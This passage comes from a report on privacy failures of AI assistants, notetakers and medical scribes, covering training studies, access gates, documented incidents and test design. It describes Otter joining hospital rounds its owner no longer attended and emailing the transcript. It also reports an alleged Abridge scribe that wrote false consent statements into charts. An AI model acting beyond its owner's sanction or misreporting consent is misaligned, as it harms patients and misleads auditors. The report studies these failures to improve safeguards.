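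*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on people's judgments. The study recruited 599 people to compare pairs of messages written by agents, mark whether each message leaked or omitted something, and explain their answers. During training, the model wrote four responses to a scenario. A judge model used people's comments on that scenario to compare the four in pairs, and training favored the responses that did best. A penalty for very short messages kept the model from scoring well by leaving everything out.

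| Model | Leaks | Omits something necessary | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, trained | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5, told to protect privacy | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

Training halved Nemotron's leaks without increasing omissions. Qwen3-8B also leaked much less, but it omitted more. The comments seem to have helped limit both leaks and omissions. With a judge that had learned people's preferences in advance and had no access to the comments, Nemotron leaked about as little but omitted something 62% of the time.

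Neither trained model came close to GPT-5.5, so a manufacturer would gain more by switching to a stronger model. Tamber and colleagues did not train a model that strong, and training might improve such a model less. No model can fully agree with human judgment either, because two people judging the same message agreed on whether it leaked information only 78% of the time.

Other training can make privacy worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start volunteering facts from memory, such as by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains its assistant to be more proactive should therefore repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

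### Steering the model from inside

A model may fail to act on a privacy norm that it represents internally. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, gave four small models descriptions of appropriate and inappropriate disclosures. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a specialist in one description and at a dinner party in the other. A simple classifier could tell appropriate from inappropriate disclosures using the models' internal activations. Yet one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of role-played conversations.

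The researchers then adjusted those numbers while the model was writing. At certain layers, they replaced the model's internal state *h* with

*h* + α(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃)

where the three *v* terms are directions associated with the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing, and α sets the strength.

This steering cut Llama 3.1's leakage in the role-plays to 5% or 0.5% (the paper gives both figures) and raised the share of appropriate responses from 57.5% to 90%. On ConfAIde, leakage fell from 24% to zero for Llama 3.1 and from 39% to 15% for Qwen 2.5, but rose from 24% to 43% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 leaked more when steered with only one of the three directions than with no steering.

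Wang and colleagues also report that steering in three directions at once can make a model's responses worse in general. They suggest steering less, which still kept Llama 3.1's leakage to 2.6% on ConfAIde. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so an app maker that rents a model from OpenAI or Google can't use it.

### Rules outside the model

Instructions, training and steering all let a model that has already read the diagnosis decide whether to disclose it. Software outside the model can check the finished draft or keep the model from reading the diagnosis.

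Goel and Gurevych had a separate model check the draft and remove whatever it flagged as inappropriate, but they did not give that model the task. Leakage fell from 38% to 10%, but the share of messages with all the necessary facts also fell, from 63% to 23%. A filter like this might well delete the lifting limit from the email to Marcus.

Privacy Conductor places a gate between the model and a clinic's documents. The gate checks the role of the person asking and reads a label on each document, which lists how sensitive the document is and which roles may receive it. It never reads the documents themselves or the wording of the request. For sensitive documents, the person asking also needs a recorded connection to the patient, so being a doctor isn't enough to open every chart. The gate refuses anything the rules don't expressly permit.

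Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 105 synthetic documents and 24 people, or 2,520 possible requests. With human-written labels, the gate followed the policy every time, permitting 259 requests and refusing 2,261. Ordinary code should be able to do this, so the test confirms that the gate works without showing whether its policy is sensible.

When language models wrote the labels, they assigned the right level of sensitivity to 78 to 86% of the documents, but got the list of permitted roles exactly right for only 23 to 80%. Depending on the model, the gate wrongly approved 9 to 64 of the 2,520 requests and wrongly refused 26 to 100. GPT-5.4's labels led to the fewest wrongful approvals but the most wrongful refusals, 39% of all legitimate requests. When the models labeled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 of the gate's decisions changed between runs. Taking a majority vote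 didn't reliably help.

Thornton and colleagues argue that a stronger model would not solve this, because a document's content doesn't determine who may read it, and somebody responsible has to decide. They suggest that a model could draft the labels and a person could approve the parts that control access, but they have not tested this.

The gate would also need two changes to protect the email to Marcus. It checks who is making the request, and the worker is allowed to read her own transcript, so it would give her assistant everything. It would have to check the email's recipient instead. It also labels whole documents, and the transcript mentions both the lifting limit and the painkillers. To release one without the other, the app would have to label individual statements.

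### Tagging information with its setting

A rule can keep a consultation out of an email only if the app can identify which statements came from the consultation. The worker could have said "I can't lift more than 20 pounds" to her doctor, her sister or Marcus himself, and once the app has saved the sentence as a memory, the wording alone doesn't show which.

Most of the refusals in the Privacy Conductor test depended on knowing which context the information came from. In 1,620 of the 2,261 refusals (72%), the request crossed from one context to another, as when someone in administration asks for a medical record. A clinic knows which department a document came from, but the wristband has to infer the setting from its location, the calendar and the conversation. It has the most evidence while it is recording, because by evening the summary may have lost details such as the greeting that named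 the doctor.

If the gate itself never makes a mistake, then

P(statement protected) = P(correct tag at capture) × P(tag still attached later)

Suppose the wristband recognizes 80% of consultations, and the app keeps the tag 90% of the time when it copies a statement into a summary or a memory. Even a perfect gate would protect only 72% of the copied statements made in consultations. A missed consultation does harm twice, because the wristband records it and the gate later treats the transcript as ordinary talk.

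A wristband can tag a conversation as confidential on weaker evidence than it needs to stop recording. If it stops by mistake, the audio is lost, but if it mistakenly tags a lunch conversation as medical, the worker can still release the text. If a mistaken tag does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken stop, the 5% threshold in the earlier example falls to about 0.5% for tagging. The threshold shouldn't go much lower, because the worker would then get so many requests to release text that she would start approving them without reading them.

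The tag also has to follow the information into every copy. The summary of the worker's day covers the clinic, the lawyer and lunch. If the whole summary gets the strictest tag of any part, the app can't use any of it in an email, and if it gets no tag, the gate has nothing to check. Tagging each statement separately avoids both problems. But according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), earlier research on memory and privacy assumed a flat list of facts and relied on the model to identify the relevant ones.

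Users might welcome tags. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled people who use AI assistants or had cut back on them. When assistants remembered their disability, participants didn't have to keep explaining it, but the assistants also brought it up in conversations where it didn't belong. Participants wanted to control where an assistant could use the information and to know where it had come from. Of the eight who discussed having a privacy switch for each thing they said, four didn't want one.

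The worker may decide that Marcus should know about her back after all, since she hurt it in his warehouse. The app should let her share that one statement without sharing what she said about the painkillers a minute later. Her lawyer may want to read the email first.

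## Incidents, and which control failed

A hospital in Ontario learned that an AI notetaker had recorded its doctors when the software emailed them a summary of their meeting. The hospital reported the breach to a regulator, so the basic facts are not in dispute. Most other public cases come from lawsuits whose allegations no court has tested. In nearly all of them, a control much simpler than recognizing the setting would have prevented the harm.

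### The Ontario liver rounds

*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) is a letter to an Ontario hospital from Denise Eades, an analyst at the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. It describes the breach based on what the hospital had reported. Doctors at the hospital meet by video for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease.

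| When | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2023 | A physician used his personal email address in the meeting group, against hospital policy | Allowing only hospital addresses in the group |
| June 2023 | He left the hospital, but the organizer did not remove him from the invitation | Canceling invitations when staff leave |
| September 2024 | He installed Otter.ai on his own device, and it could read his personal calendar | Having Otter join only the meetings he chose |
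| September 23, 2024 | Otter joined the rounds through the old invitation and recorded them | A lobby where the host admits each participant |
| After the meeting | Otter emailed a summary and access to the transcript to the people on the invitation | Having Otter ask its owner before sending anything |
| During the cleanup | The hospital told the physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, and he did not respond | A direct request from the hospital to Otter |

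The doctors had discussed seven patients who were in the hospital for treatment. The transcript included their names, diagnoses and treatment.

The email was addressed to 65 people. When the hospital asked them to delete it, 53 replied that they had done so or had never received it. The other 12 had apparently left the hospital. On December 17, twelve weeks after the meeting, the hospital reported the breach and sent letters to five of the seven patients; the other two had died.

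Eades recommended that the hospital ask Otter itself to delete the patients' information, remove the email from the accounts of the 12 people who had left, check that departing staff lose access to calendar invitations, and require a lobby for every virtual meeting about patients. Her other four recommendations cover the hospital's breach procedure, personal devices, oversight of AI tools, and warnings to staff about penalties. She asked for a progress report by January 27, 2026.

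The lobby would probably have been the most useful of these on the day, because the host would have had to admit a participant nobody expected. But it would not stop a notetaker like Granola's, which never appears as a participant. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a complaint that quotes the company's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there."

The hospital had already blocked Otter on its own network, but that would not have prevented this breach because the physician no longer worked there and had Otter on his personal device. Its new policy of checking the participant list before discussing patients is more relevant, though it relies on busy doctors to do it every time.

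Eades addressed her recommendations to the hospital, so they don't cover Otter's design. In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa treats the notetaker as an AI agent that acted for the physician without his direct involvement. It attended the rounds even though he had not done so since leaving.

Setting detection might have helped here. Otter had the invitation to hepatology rounds before anyone spoke, and the invitation probably showed that the meeting was medical. If the software had recognized the setting, it could have asked the physician to confirm that he wanted to record. But Otter could also have stayed out of any meeting its owner had not joined, a rule that requires no understanding of medicine. People who send notetakers to meetings they can't attend would then have to approve those meetings individually.

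### Notetakers that keep recording after someone leaves

In the same month as the Ontario breach, the machine-learning engineer Alex Bilzerian had a Zoom call with a venture capital firm. UC Today reports that a few minutes after the call, Otter emailed him a transcript that included several hours of conversation recorded after the call had formally ended. According to NHPR's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* (2025), he said the transcript contained "intimate, confidential details" about a business.

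A similar email led to a lawsuit in New Jersey. Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist at Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services, lost her job in a video meeting with three managers on February 3, 2025. The company was using Fireflies.ai to record the meeting and take notes, as Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026) explains. Waninger alleges that the managers stayed on the call after she left, and that one described a possible replacement as "hopefully a relatively strapping young man". The notetaker then allegedly emailed her a link to the transcript.

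She sued for sex discrimination on August 12, 2026. By the end of that month, no court had decided whether her allegations were true, according to The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call...*.

A notetaker could have recognized from the first few sentences that Waninger's meeting was a confidential personnel matter, but that would not necessarily have changed anything, because an employer may want a record of a dismissal. The important change came when she left, which meeting software normally registers automatically. The notetaker could use that information to send each person only what it recorded while that person was present. Bilzerian and Waninger would then have received nothing said after they left.

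The company could also have turned off automatic sharing, as Clifford Chance advises. Someone would then have had to send Waninger the transcript manually, and would presumably have read the end of it first.

Either change would have protected the managers' conversation, but it might also have kept Waninger from learning of evidence for her claim. The remark was probably confidential but not privileged, so if she had sued anyway, she could have demanded the transcript.

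### The Sharp lawsuit

In the lawsuits over clinical scribes, the plaintiffs say that nobody asked them before recording their medical consultations. The parties do not dispute that the software was in a medical consultation.

Jose Saucedo saw a clinician at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025. He says he learned only later, from his medical notes, that an AI scribe made by Abridge had recorded the visit. He filed a proposed class action against the clinic's parent, Sharp HealthCare, on November 26, 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he wants damages and corrections to his medical records.

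In their most serious allegation, Saucedo's lawyers say that Abridge automatically added statements to charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when this had not happened (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). They also say that when Saucedo complained, the clinic apologized, confirmed that it had recorded him, and told him that the audio could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

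If the allegation is true, two controls failed. The clinician did not get consent before recording, and the automatic sentence in the chart hid that failure. An auditor checking Sharp's charts for consent would have found it documented in every chart that contained the sentence.

The scribe could check its transcript for the consent conversation before adding the consent statement, but a careful clinician asks before recording starts, so the transcript may not contain the question. Fisher Phillips' *New Class Action Targets Healthcare AI Recordings* (2025) recommends turning off automatic consent statements and having a person confirm consent each time. This is safer, though a hurried clinician could still confirm consent without asking the patient.

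EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for requesting consent, but a script doesn't stop the recorder from starting if the clinician skips it.

According to the lawsuit's estimate, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. The patient estimate may include people who agreed to be recorded.

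Sharp declined to discuss the case but told reporters that safety and privacy were its top priorities, according to ArcaMax. The case was still open in April 2026, when EMARKETER reported on it.

### The Sutter and MemorialCare lawsuit

In April 2026, three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California health systems that use Abridge, in federal court. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), by their law firm, Potter Handy, sets out the case. Two of the patients had visited Sutter and one had visited MemorialCare in the previous six months.

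The patients allege that neither health system had a standard procedure for getting consent. They say clinicians did not have to follow a script, and no reliable light or sound signaled to patients that the scribe was recording. They also say they never signed the written authorization that California requires before a provider discloses medical information to an outside company.

The complaint has less detail than Saucedo's. It omits the dates of the patients' own visits, the clinicians' names, and how the patients learned of the recordings. Much of what it alleges about Abridge's handling of the audio is "upon information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs believe it but don't know it firsthand. The claim about false consent statements comes from the Sharp lawsuit, so it should not be held against Sutter or MemorialCare.

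According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the patients' main legal theory is that the violation occurs at the moment of recording. If a court accepts this theory, deleting the audio quickly or editing the note carefully might limit the harm but would not undo the violation. A provider would have to get consent before recording started.

According to Alston & Bird, the case was at an early stage in April 2026 and no court had tested the allegations. Abridge is not a defendant. It was still promoting its partnership with Sutter in August 2026, when it published *The Evolution of Enterprise AI at Sutter* (2026).

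More lawsuits followed that autumn. A class action in Pittsburgh alleges that health care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law (O'Brien, 2026, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*). In Ohio, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital over its use of Abridge's scribe. According to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the parent's two children had received care there, including mental health care, and the parent says nobody mentioned the scribe. The parent also alleges that Abridge used recordings to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

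A scribe that refused to start until someone had recorded the patient's answer would have addressed all these complaints more directly than setting detection.

### Recordings that started by mistake

Voice assistants were capturing medical conversations years before clinical scribes became common. Apple's Siri listens for a phrase such as "Hey Siri" and then records what follows. In July 2019, a contractor told the Guardian that people hired to grade Siri's recordings regularly heard private conversations, including some between doctors and patients, that Siri had recorded after starting by mistake. The sound of a zipper could trigger it. The contractor said the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker were the most frequent sources of these recordings.

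Two controls failed in succession. The wake-phrase detector responded to the wrong sound, and Apple then let contractors listen to some of the recordings without clearly telling users. Apple suspended the grading program after the article. It later stopped keeping audio by default and asked users to opt in to sharing it.

Apple also agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over accidental Siri recordings. Glacis' *The Sharp HealthCare Complaint* mentions this settlement along with a class action over Amazon's Alexa. According to Reuters, one plaintiff in the Apple case said he received advertisements for a surgical treatment after discussing it with his doctor. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish that Siri caused the advertisements.

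A second check could have discarded many of the recordings before they left the device. A doctor asking a patient about chest pain is not making a request to Siri, and software could delete the clip for that reason alone. Recognizing the conversation as medical would have been another reason to delete it.

This second check would not help with the injured worker's wristband, which is meant to record conversations that aren't addressed to it. People nearby may also not notice a wearable, so the worker's lawyer might never know that one was running. Clifford Chance warns employers about smart glasses and about personal recorders shaped like tie clips and credit cards.

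### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

It would be wrong to conclude from a handful of incidents that assistants rarely fail in confidential settings, or from a run of lawsuits that they often do. Suppose assistants encounter *N* confidential conversations, mishandle a share *r* of them, and each failure has a chance *d* of becoming public. The expected number of public incidents is

K = N × r × d

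so the failure rate is K / (N × d). If there were 10 public incidents among 10 million confidential conversations, and one failure in 100 became public, the failure rate would be 0.01%. If only one failure in 100,000 became public, it would be 10%. The same 10 incidents fit both.

Nobody knows *N* or *d*. According to NHPR, Otter said in 2025 that it had processed more than a billion meetings for about 25 million users, but it did not say how many of the meetings were confidential.

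Any given incident probably has a small chance of becoming public, and that chance varies by product. The Ontario hospital, Bilzerian and Waninger all found out because software emailed a transcript to the wrong people. Saucedo found out because he happened to read his notes. The Siri recordings became news because a contractor talked to a journalist. If a wristband records a consultation and shows the transcript only to its wearer, the doctor has no such clue, and the wearer may not consider the recording a failure.

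Patients who suspect a problem may also be unable to check the recording. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington State judge ruled in 2026 that patients have no right to an AI scribe's audio, which the judge compared to handwritten notes. The audio may also no longer exist by the time a patient asks for it.

The incidents are more useful for finding out which controls break:

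| Incident | Signal available at the time | Control that failed or was missing | Would setting detection have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario liver rounds, 2024 | An invitation to medical rounds, and the absence of the notetaker's owner | Removing former staff from invitations, screening participants, and approving emails before they go out | Yes, if Otter had then asked its owner before joining |
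| Bilzerian's investor call, 2024 | The end of the call | Stopping the recording, and limiting the transcript to the part he attended | Not much |
| Marathon dismissal, 2025 (alleged) | Waninger's departure from the call | Limiting the transcript to the part she attended, and turning off automatic sharing | Not much, since the company may have wanted a record |
| Sharp, 2025 (alleged) | A known consultation, with no consent from the patient | Getting consent before recording, and documenting it accurately | No |
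| Sutter and MemorialCare, 2026 lawsuit (alleged) | A known consultation, with no consent from the patient | A standard consent procedure, and a clear sign that the scribe was recording | No |
| Accidental Siri recordings, reported in 2019 | Speech that contained no request to Siri | Detecting the wake phrase correctly, and limiting who could hear the audio | Yes, as a second check before the audio left the device |

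## How to measure reliability

Public incidents can't show how often assistants fail, so someone has to test a device on conversations already known to be confidential or ordinary and count its mistakes. The choice of measure matters because the same device could score 97% on one common measure and 10% on another.

### What to count

Recall is the share of confidential conversations that a device recognizes, and specificity is the share of ordinary ones that it correctly treats as ordinary. Testers should report both for each kind of setting, because an overall figure can hide total failure in one of them. Suppose a test has 80 clinic visits, 15 meetings at law offices and 5 telehealth calls. A device that recognized everything except the telehealth calls would have an overall recall of 95%, but it would record every telehealth call its owner made.

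Neither figure shows how much the device recorded or what it did afterwards. For a device that someone wears all day, four more measures matter:

- *Confidential speech kept*, in seconds. This includes what people said before the pause, everything in the sessions the device missed, and anything it recorded by resuming too early.
- *False pauses per day*, with the ordinary minutes they cost.
- *Time to resume* after a confidential conversation ends.
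- *Disclosures per later task*, such as the share of emails that reveal something from the consultation.

An average can be misleading here too. A device that keeps an average of 60 seconds from each 20-minute visit may be recording the first minute of every visit, or pausing instantly in 19 of every 20 visits and recording the other in full. Testers should therefore publish the whole distribution.

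To measure disclosure, evaluators also need to count the necessary facts that the assistant included. Reporting leaks among attempted tasks, as Goel and Gurevych do, also helps, because an assistant then gets no credit for refusing to write the email. If two agents negotiate over several messages, the count should cover the whole exchange, as in *Loose Lips* (2026), which tracks cumulative leakage over six rounds of conversation.

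### The base-rate problem

Suppose the injured worker wears her device for 15 hours a day, and its software judges each minute separately, with 95% recall and 97% specificity. That makes 900 one-minute windows a day. She has roughly one 20-minute confidential visit a week, so on average 3 of those windows are confidential.

It correctly flags 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 windows a day. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 897, which is about 27. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore

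2.85 / (2.85 + 26.9) ≈ 9.6%

For an alarm to have a 50% chance of being right, false alarms would have to fall to 2.85 a day, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% (99.7% specificity). Raising recall to 100% would barely help, adding only 0.15 correct alarms a day.

Whether 10% precision is acceptable depends on what the device does after an alarm. If it pauses for a minute each time, the worker loses 27 minutes of ordinary recording, or 3% of her day. When a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, pausing is justified if an alarm has more than a 5% chance of being correct. These alarms are correct 10% of the time, so this detector might be good enough. If the device instead buzzes and prompts her to decide, it will interrupt her about 30 times a day, and she will probably turn the feature off.

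Many tests avoid the base-rate problem by including a far higher share of positive cases than occurs in real life. *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026), which tests whether voice agents speak up at the right times, balances its 1,182 samples between cases that call for an intervention and cases that don't. Recall and false positive rates from a balanced test can carry over to daily life, but precision and overall accuracy can't.

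*Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system for practicing difficult workplace conversations and tests four models on 148 synthetic conversations. In 28 of these, a manager disclosed confidential ratings. Each model caught all 28 and wrongly flagged 2 to 5 of the other 120, for a precision of 85 to 93%. If only one real conversation in 100 contained such a disclosure, precision would fall to about 20 to 38% at the same error rates.

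### From minutes to conversations

A device should combine its judgments before acting, because a person experiences a conversation as a whole rather than as 20 separate windows. *Reconsideration on evaluation of machine learning models in continuous monitoring using wearables* (2023) makes this argument for health sensors, where a model with over 90% accuracy on short segments can still produce many false notifications. The consumer heart monitors it reviews notify the wearer only when the results from several segments meet a criterion.

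The choice of criterion makes a large difference. The worker's week contains 315 stretches of 20 minutes, one of which is the visit. Suppose the detector's errors are independent and the device pauses for the rest of a stretch once some number of one-minute windows in it have triggered the detector.

| Windows needed to pause | False pauses a week | Chance that a pause is right | Average share of the visit recorded first |
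|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.6 | 13% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 54% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 93% | 26% |

Pausing at the first alarm would cause too many false pauses, since 46% of ordinary stretches contain at least one false alarm. Waiting for five alarms nearly eliminates false pauses, but the device then records the first five minutes of the visit, unless its buffer is long enough for it to erase them.

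In practice, errors in successive windows are not independent. A medical drama on television may trigger the detector for 40 minutes, and a consultation in a language the detector handles badly may never trigger it. If errors were perfectly correlated, the detector would misread 3% of ordinary stretches from start to finish and miss 5% of visits entirely. Waiting for more windows would then delay every pause without preventing any mistakes, and the worker would still have about 9 false pauses a week.

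Fall detection offers some evidence on how errors cluster, because falls are also rare events in a long recording. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, tested five detectors on real falls recorded by lower-back sensors. They scored each detector on separate windows cut from the recordings and on the alarms it raised while running through the whole recording. The number of false windows per false alarm ranged from 1.09 to 6.07 across the detectors. At those ratios, the worker's 27 false windows a day would become 4 to 25 false alarms. The comparison is rough because the study's windows overlapped and the worker's don't.

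The two scoring methods also gave different detectors the top score in 6 of 20 comparisons. A manufacturer that chose a detector by its score on separate clips could therefore choose the wrong one.

Aderinola and colleagues also show why a single pair of numbers isn't enough. Their best detector found 75% of falls with 0.35 false alarms an hour, and 94% with 3.41 an hour at a lower threshold. Over a 15-hour day, those rates produce about 5 and 51 false alarms. Much lower false alarm rates are possible for falls. *Long-term Detection System for Six Kinds of Abnormal Behavior of the Elderly* (2024) cites a study lasting over three years that reached 80% sensitivity (recall) with one false alarm per 40 hours of use.

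### What a delay costs

A device that recognizes every consultation but takes 60 seconds to do so still records 5% of a 20-minute visit and a third of a three-minute phone call with a lawyer.

If the device records missed conversations in full and never resumes early, the share of confidential speech it keeps is

(1 − R) + R × d / L

where R is recall, d is the delay and L is the length of the conversation. With 95% recall, a 60-second delay and 20-minute visits, this comes to 9.75%. Misses and delay contribute almost equally, so a manufacturer that halved its delay would protect about as much speech as one that halved its misses.

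The formula weights all seconds equally, which understates the harm of a delay in a clinic, where patients often explain in the first minute why they have come.

### How to build a test

Synthetic dialogue is the cheapest way to get thousands of labeled conversations, because whoever requests a dialogue already knows what it is about. But this also makes the dialogues too tidy. For CONCORD, Srivastava and colleagues had a language model write location, Wi-Fi and calendar data that would explain vague phrases in each conversation, such as "here". A real user's calendar may not explain them. CONCORD's dialogues also all have exactly two speakers, so they don't include cases where someone else, such as a relative, walks in.

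Synthetic cases can also be too easy to separate good models from bad ones. The perfect recall in *Conversation Coach* may reflect how plainly the managers broke the rules. Even without that problem, catching 28 out of 28 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A manufacturer therefore needs about 300 consultations without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1%.

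Matched pairs are better for finding out what a device responds to. The tester plays the same conversation twice and changes one cue, as Wang and colleagues did in VoxSafeBench by adding a voice in the background. A tester could play the wristband one recording twice, first with "Dr. Sharma" in the calendar and then with "lunch". If it pauses only for "Dr. Sharma", it is relying on the calendar and will miss an emergency visit that isn't listed there. But real consultations differ from ordinary talk in many ways at once, so success on matched pairs doesn't predict success in a clinic.

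Staged visits with actors have natural speech and a known right answer. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) used five scripted medical visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes. Three medical students played the patient, clinician and interpreter. The researchers then played the recordings to two commercial scribes and found 11 of the mistakes in one scribe's notes and 12 in the other's.

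Nobody could have run this experiment ethically on real patients. But five scripts are very few, and actors rarely wander off the subject the way patients do. Staging can also greatly overstate a detector's performance, as it did in the Indian study of geofences around clinics.

Replaying recordings gives every device the same test, which helps when vendors update their software without notice. But nobody in a recording can answer if the device asks whether to pause. A loudspeaker also makes all the voices come from one place. *WearVox* (Lin et al., 2026) found that audio from several microphones helped models distinguish speech addressed to the device from background speech, and a replay through one loudspeaker would remove much of that information.

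Old recordings can cause unexpected errors. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which describes an assistant that gives its wearer hints during conversations, reused recordings of research meetings. The speakers had read out strings of digits for an unrelated task, and the software misidentified the digits as dates.

Only a field trial can show how often a device pauses by mistake in ordinary life. The closest precedent is *PrivacEye* (Steil, Koelle and colleagues, 2018), which describes a head-mounted camera that uses the wearer's eye movements to decide when to reopen its privacy shutter. *PrivacEye* tested the software on about 70 hours of video that 17 students had recorded on a university campus, without the shutter, and later labeled.

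The software was correct about 73% of the time when it had trained on other recordings of the same person. For someone new, no version beat a program that always gave the most common answer. The shutter would also have closed more often than it should have by the students' own labels, which was about once every 8.2 minutes. That rate is probably unusual, because the researchers had asked the students not to stay anywhere for more than half an hour.

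Audits of past incidents are a good source of test cases. After the Ontario breach, for example, evaluators could test whether a notetaker joins a medical meeting that its owner isn't attending.

### Who decides the right answer

A tester has to make at least three separate judgments to decide which conversations count as confidential. The first is whether a conversation is a medical consultation, which is close to a plain fact that the tester can usually check against the clinic's schedule. The second is whether it is privileged, which is a legal question. The third is whether the people in it want it recorded, which is up to them.

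Lawyers often disagree about whether a communication is privileged. Vinjumur's *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* describes a collection of emails from the energy company Enron that reviewers labeled for privilege in 2010. Two reviewers independently judged 730 items, each an email with its attachments, and disagreed on 76 (about 10%). A senior litigator resolved the disagreements.

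A disagreement rate of 10% sounds low, but it can hide a lot of disagreement when most items are obviously unprivileged. Take the worker's 900 windows. If two judges each marked three as confidential, and none of their choices matched, they would still agree on 894 of the 900, or 99.3%. For this reason researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

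Perfect agreement gives 1, and the two judges here would get about zero. The students who labeled CONCORD's dialogues reached 0.78.

Disagreement between reviewers can limit measured recall. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026), which covers relevance to a lawsuit rather than privilege, junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those the junior lawyers accepted. If the junior lawyers had the final say, recall measured against the expert's judgments could not have exceeded about two thirds, even with perfect software. In older studies that the paper cites, one expert judged the same documents at different times. Of the documents he accepted at least once, he accepted only 60 to 81% both times.

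Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their rule is right. Two investigators in the interpreter study agreed on 39 of 40 decisions, but they had chosen to count cases where the interpreter left something out and the scribe then recorded, without support, that the patient had denied a symptom. Excluding those cases lowers one scribe's rate from 55% to 45%.

The people in a recording are the best judges of their own preferences. Steil and colleagues asked wearers, "How appropriate is it that a camera is in the scene?" and treated the two lowest ratings on a seven-point scale as sensitive. Wang and Zhang also had wearers label their own footage. Neither study collected labels from the other people in the footage. In a consultation, the patient and the doctor should both label the conversation, and if either wants it off the record, the correct action is to stop.

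### Accents, languages and consent

A test can make a device look fairer than it is by leaving out speech the device would have failed on. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic clip in which a speech recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 6.8% of the Indian English clips and 9.2% of the African English ones, compared with 1.4 to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. They had good reason to remove garbled clips, which aren't a useful test, and they published the disparity. But the remaining clips are the ones a recognizer could transcribe accurately, so the results may overstate how well a device would work in a clinic for patients with strong accents.

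Results can also differ within one bilingual visit. In the test by Rabotin and colleagues, 80% of the interpreter's mistakes about what the patient had said reached one scribe's notes, and 100% reached the other's. For mistakes about what the clinician had said, the figures were 30% and 20%. An average over both speakers would have hidden this difference, so evaluators should report recall separately for each language and accent.

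The most realistic test would use thousands of real consultations, but collecting them would cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Somebody usually has to listen to the audio to label it. *Removing Speech, Keeping Activities* describes this as slow and costly even for household sounds, and here the listener would hear people discuss their symptoms and lawsuits. Reusing existing recordings also raises a consent problem, because the speakers agreed to a different use. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026) avoids recording anyone new by combining a public dataset with a simulated community.

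Researchers may not need audio to test pauses. The device could log when it paused and resumed, and participants could write down when their appointments started and ended. Comparing the two lists gives recall, delay, false pauses and time to resume. The lists are still sensitive, since anyone reading them could learn that a participant saw a lawyer on Tuesday, but they contain none of the conversation.

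### Specifying the missing test

No public test seems to measure whether an assistant pauses, or changes what it later discloses, when its wearer enters a medical or legal meeting. Some recent tests measure something similar, which is whether an assistant responds at the right times. *Omni-Life* (2026) counts unwanted responses per minute of required silence and includes 110 videos in which the assistant should say nothing. *ProactiveAudioBench* (2026) scores the timing of responses, and any extra ones, during continuous listening. But an assistant can stay silent while recording everything. Tests of agents measure disclosure, but they give the agent the information, so the agent never has to recognize the setting where someone first shared it.

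The missing test could use actors and cover six settings: a medical visit in person, a telehealth call from home, a therapy session, a meeting at a lawyer's office, a phone call with a lawyer, and a personnel meeting at work. Sixty 20-minute sessions per setting would make 360 sessions, or 120 hours of acting. A third of the sessions in each setting should be in a language other than English. The actors should wear the device, and the location and calendar data should sometimes be missing or wrong.

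Each session should begin and end with ordinary conversation so that the device has to detect when the confidential part starts and stops. Some of these transitions should be difficult to detect. For example, a client could talk about traffic for five minutes before asking for advice, a doctor could leave the room for a while and come back, or a dinner guest could take a doctor aside to ask about a lump.

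The test also needs near misses, which resemble confidential settings but aren't:

- a visit to the vet, with an examination table and questions about symptoms
- a medical or courtroom drama on television
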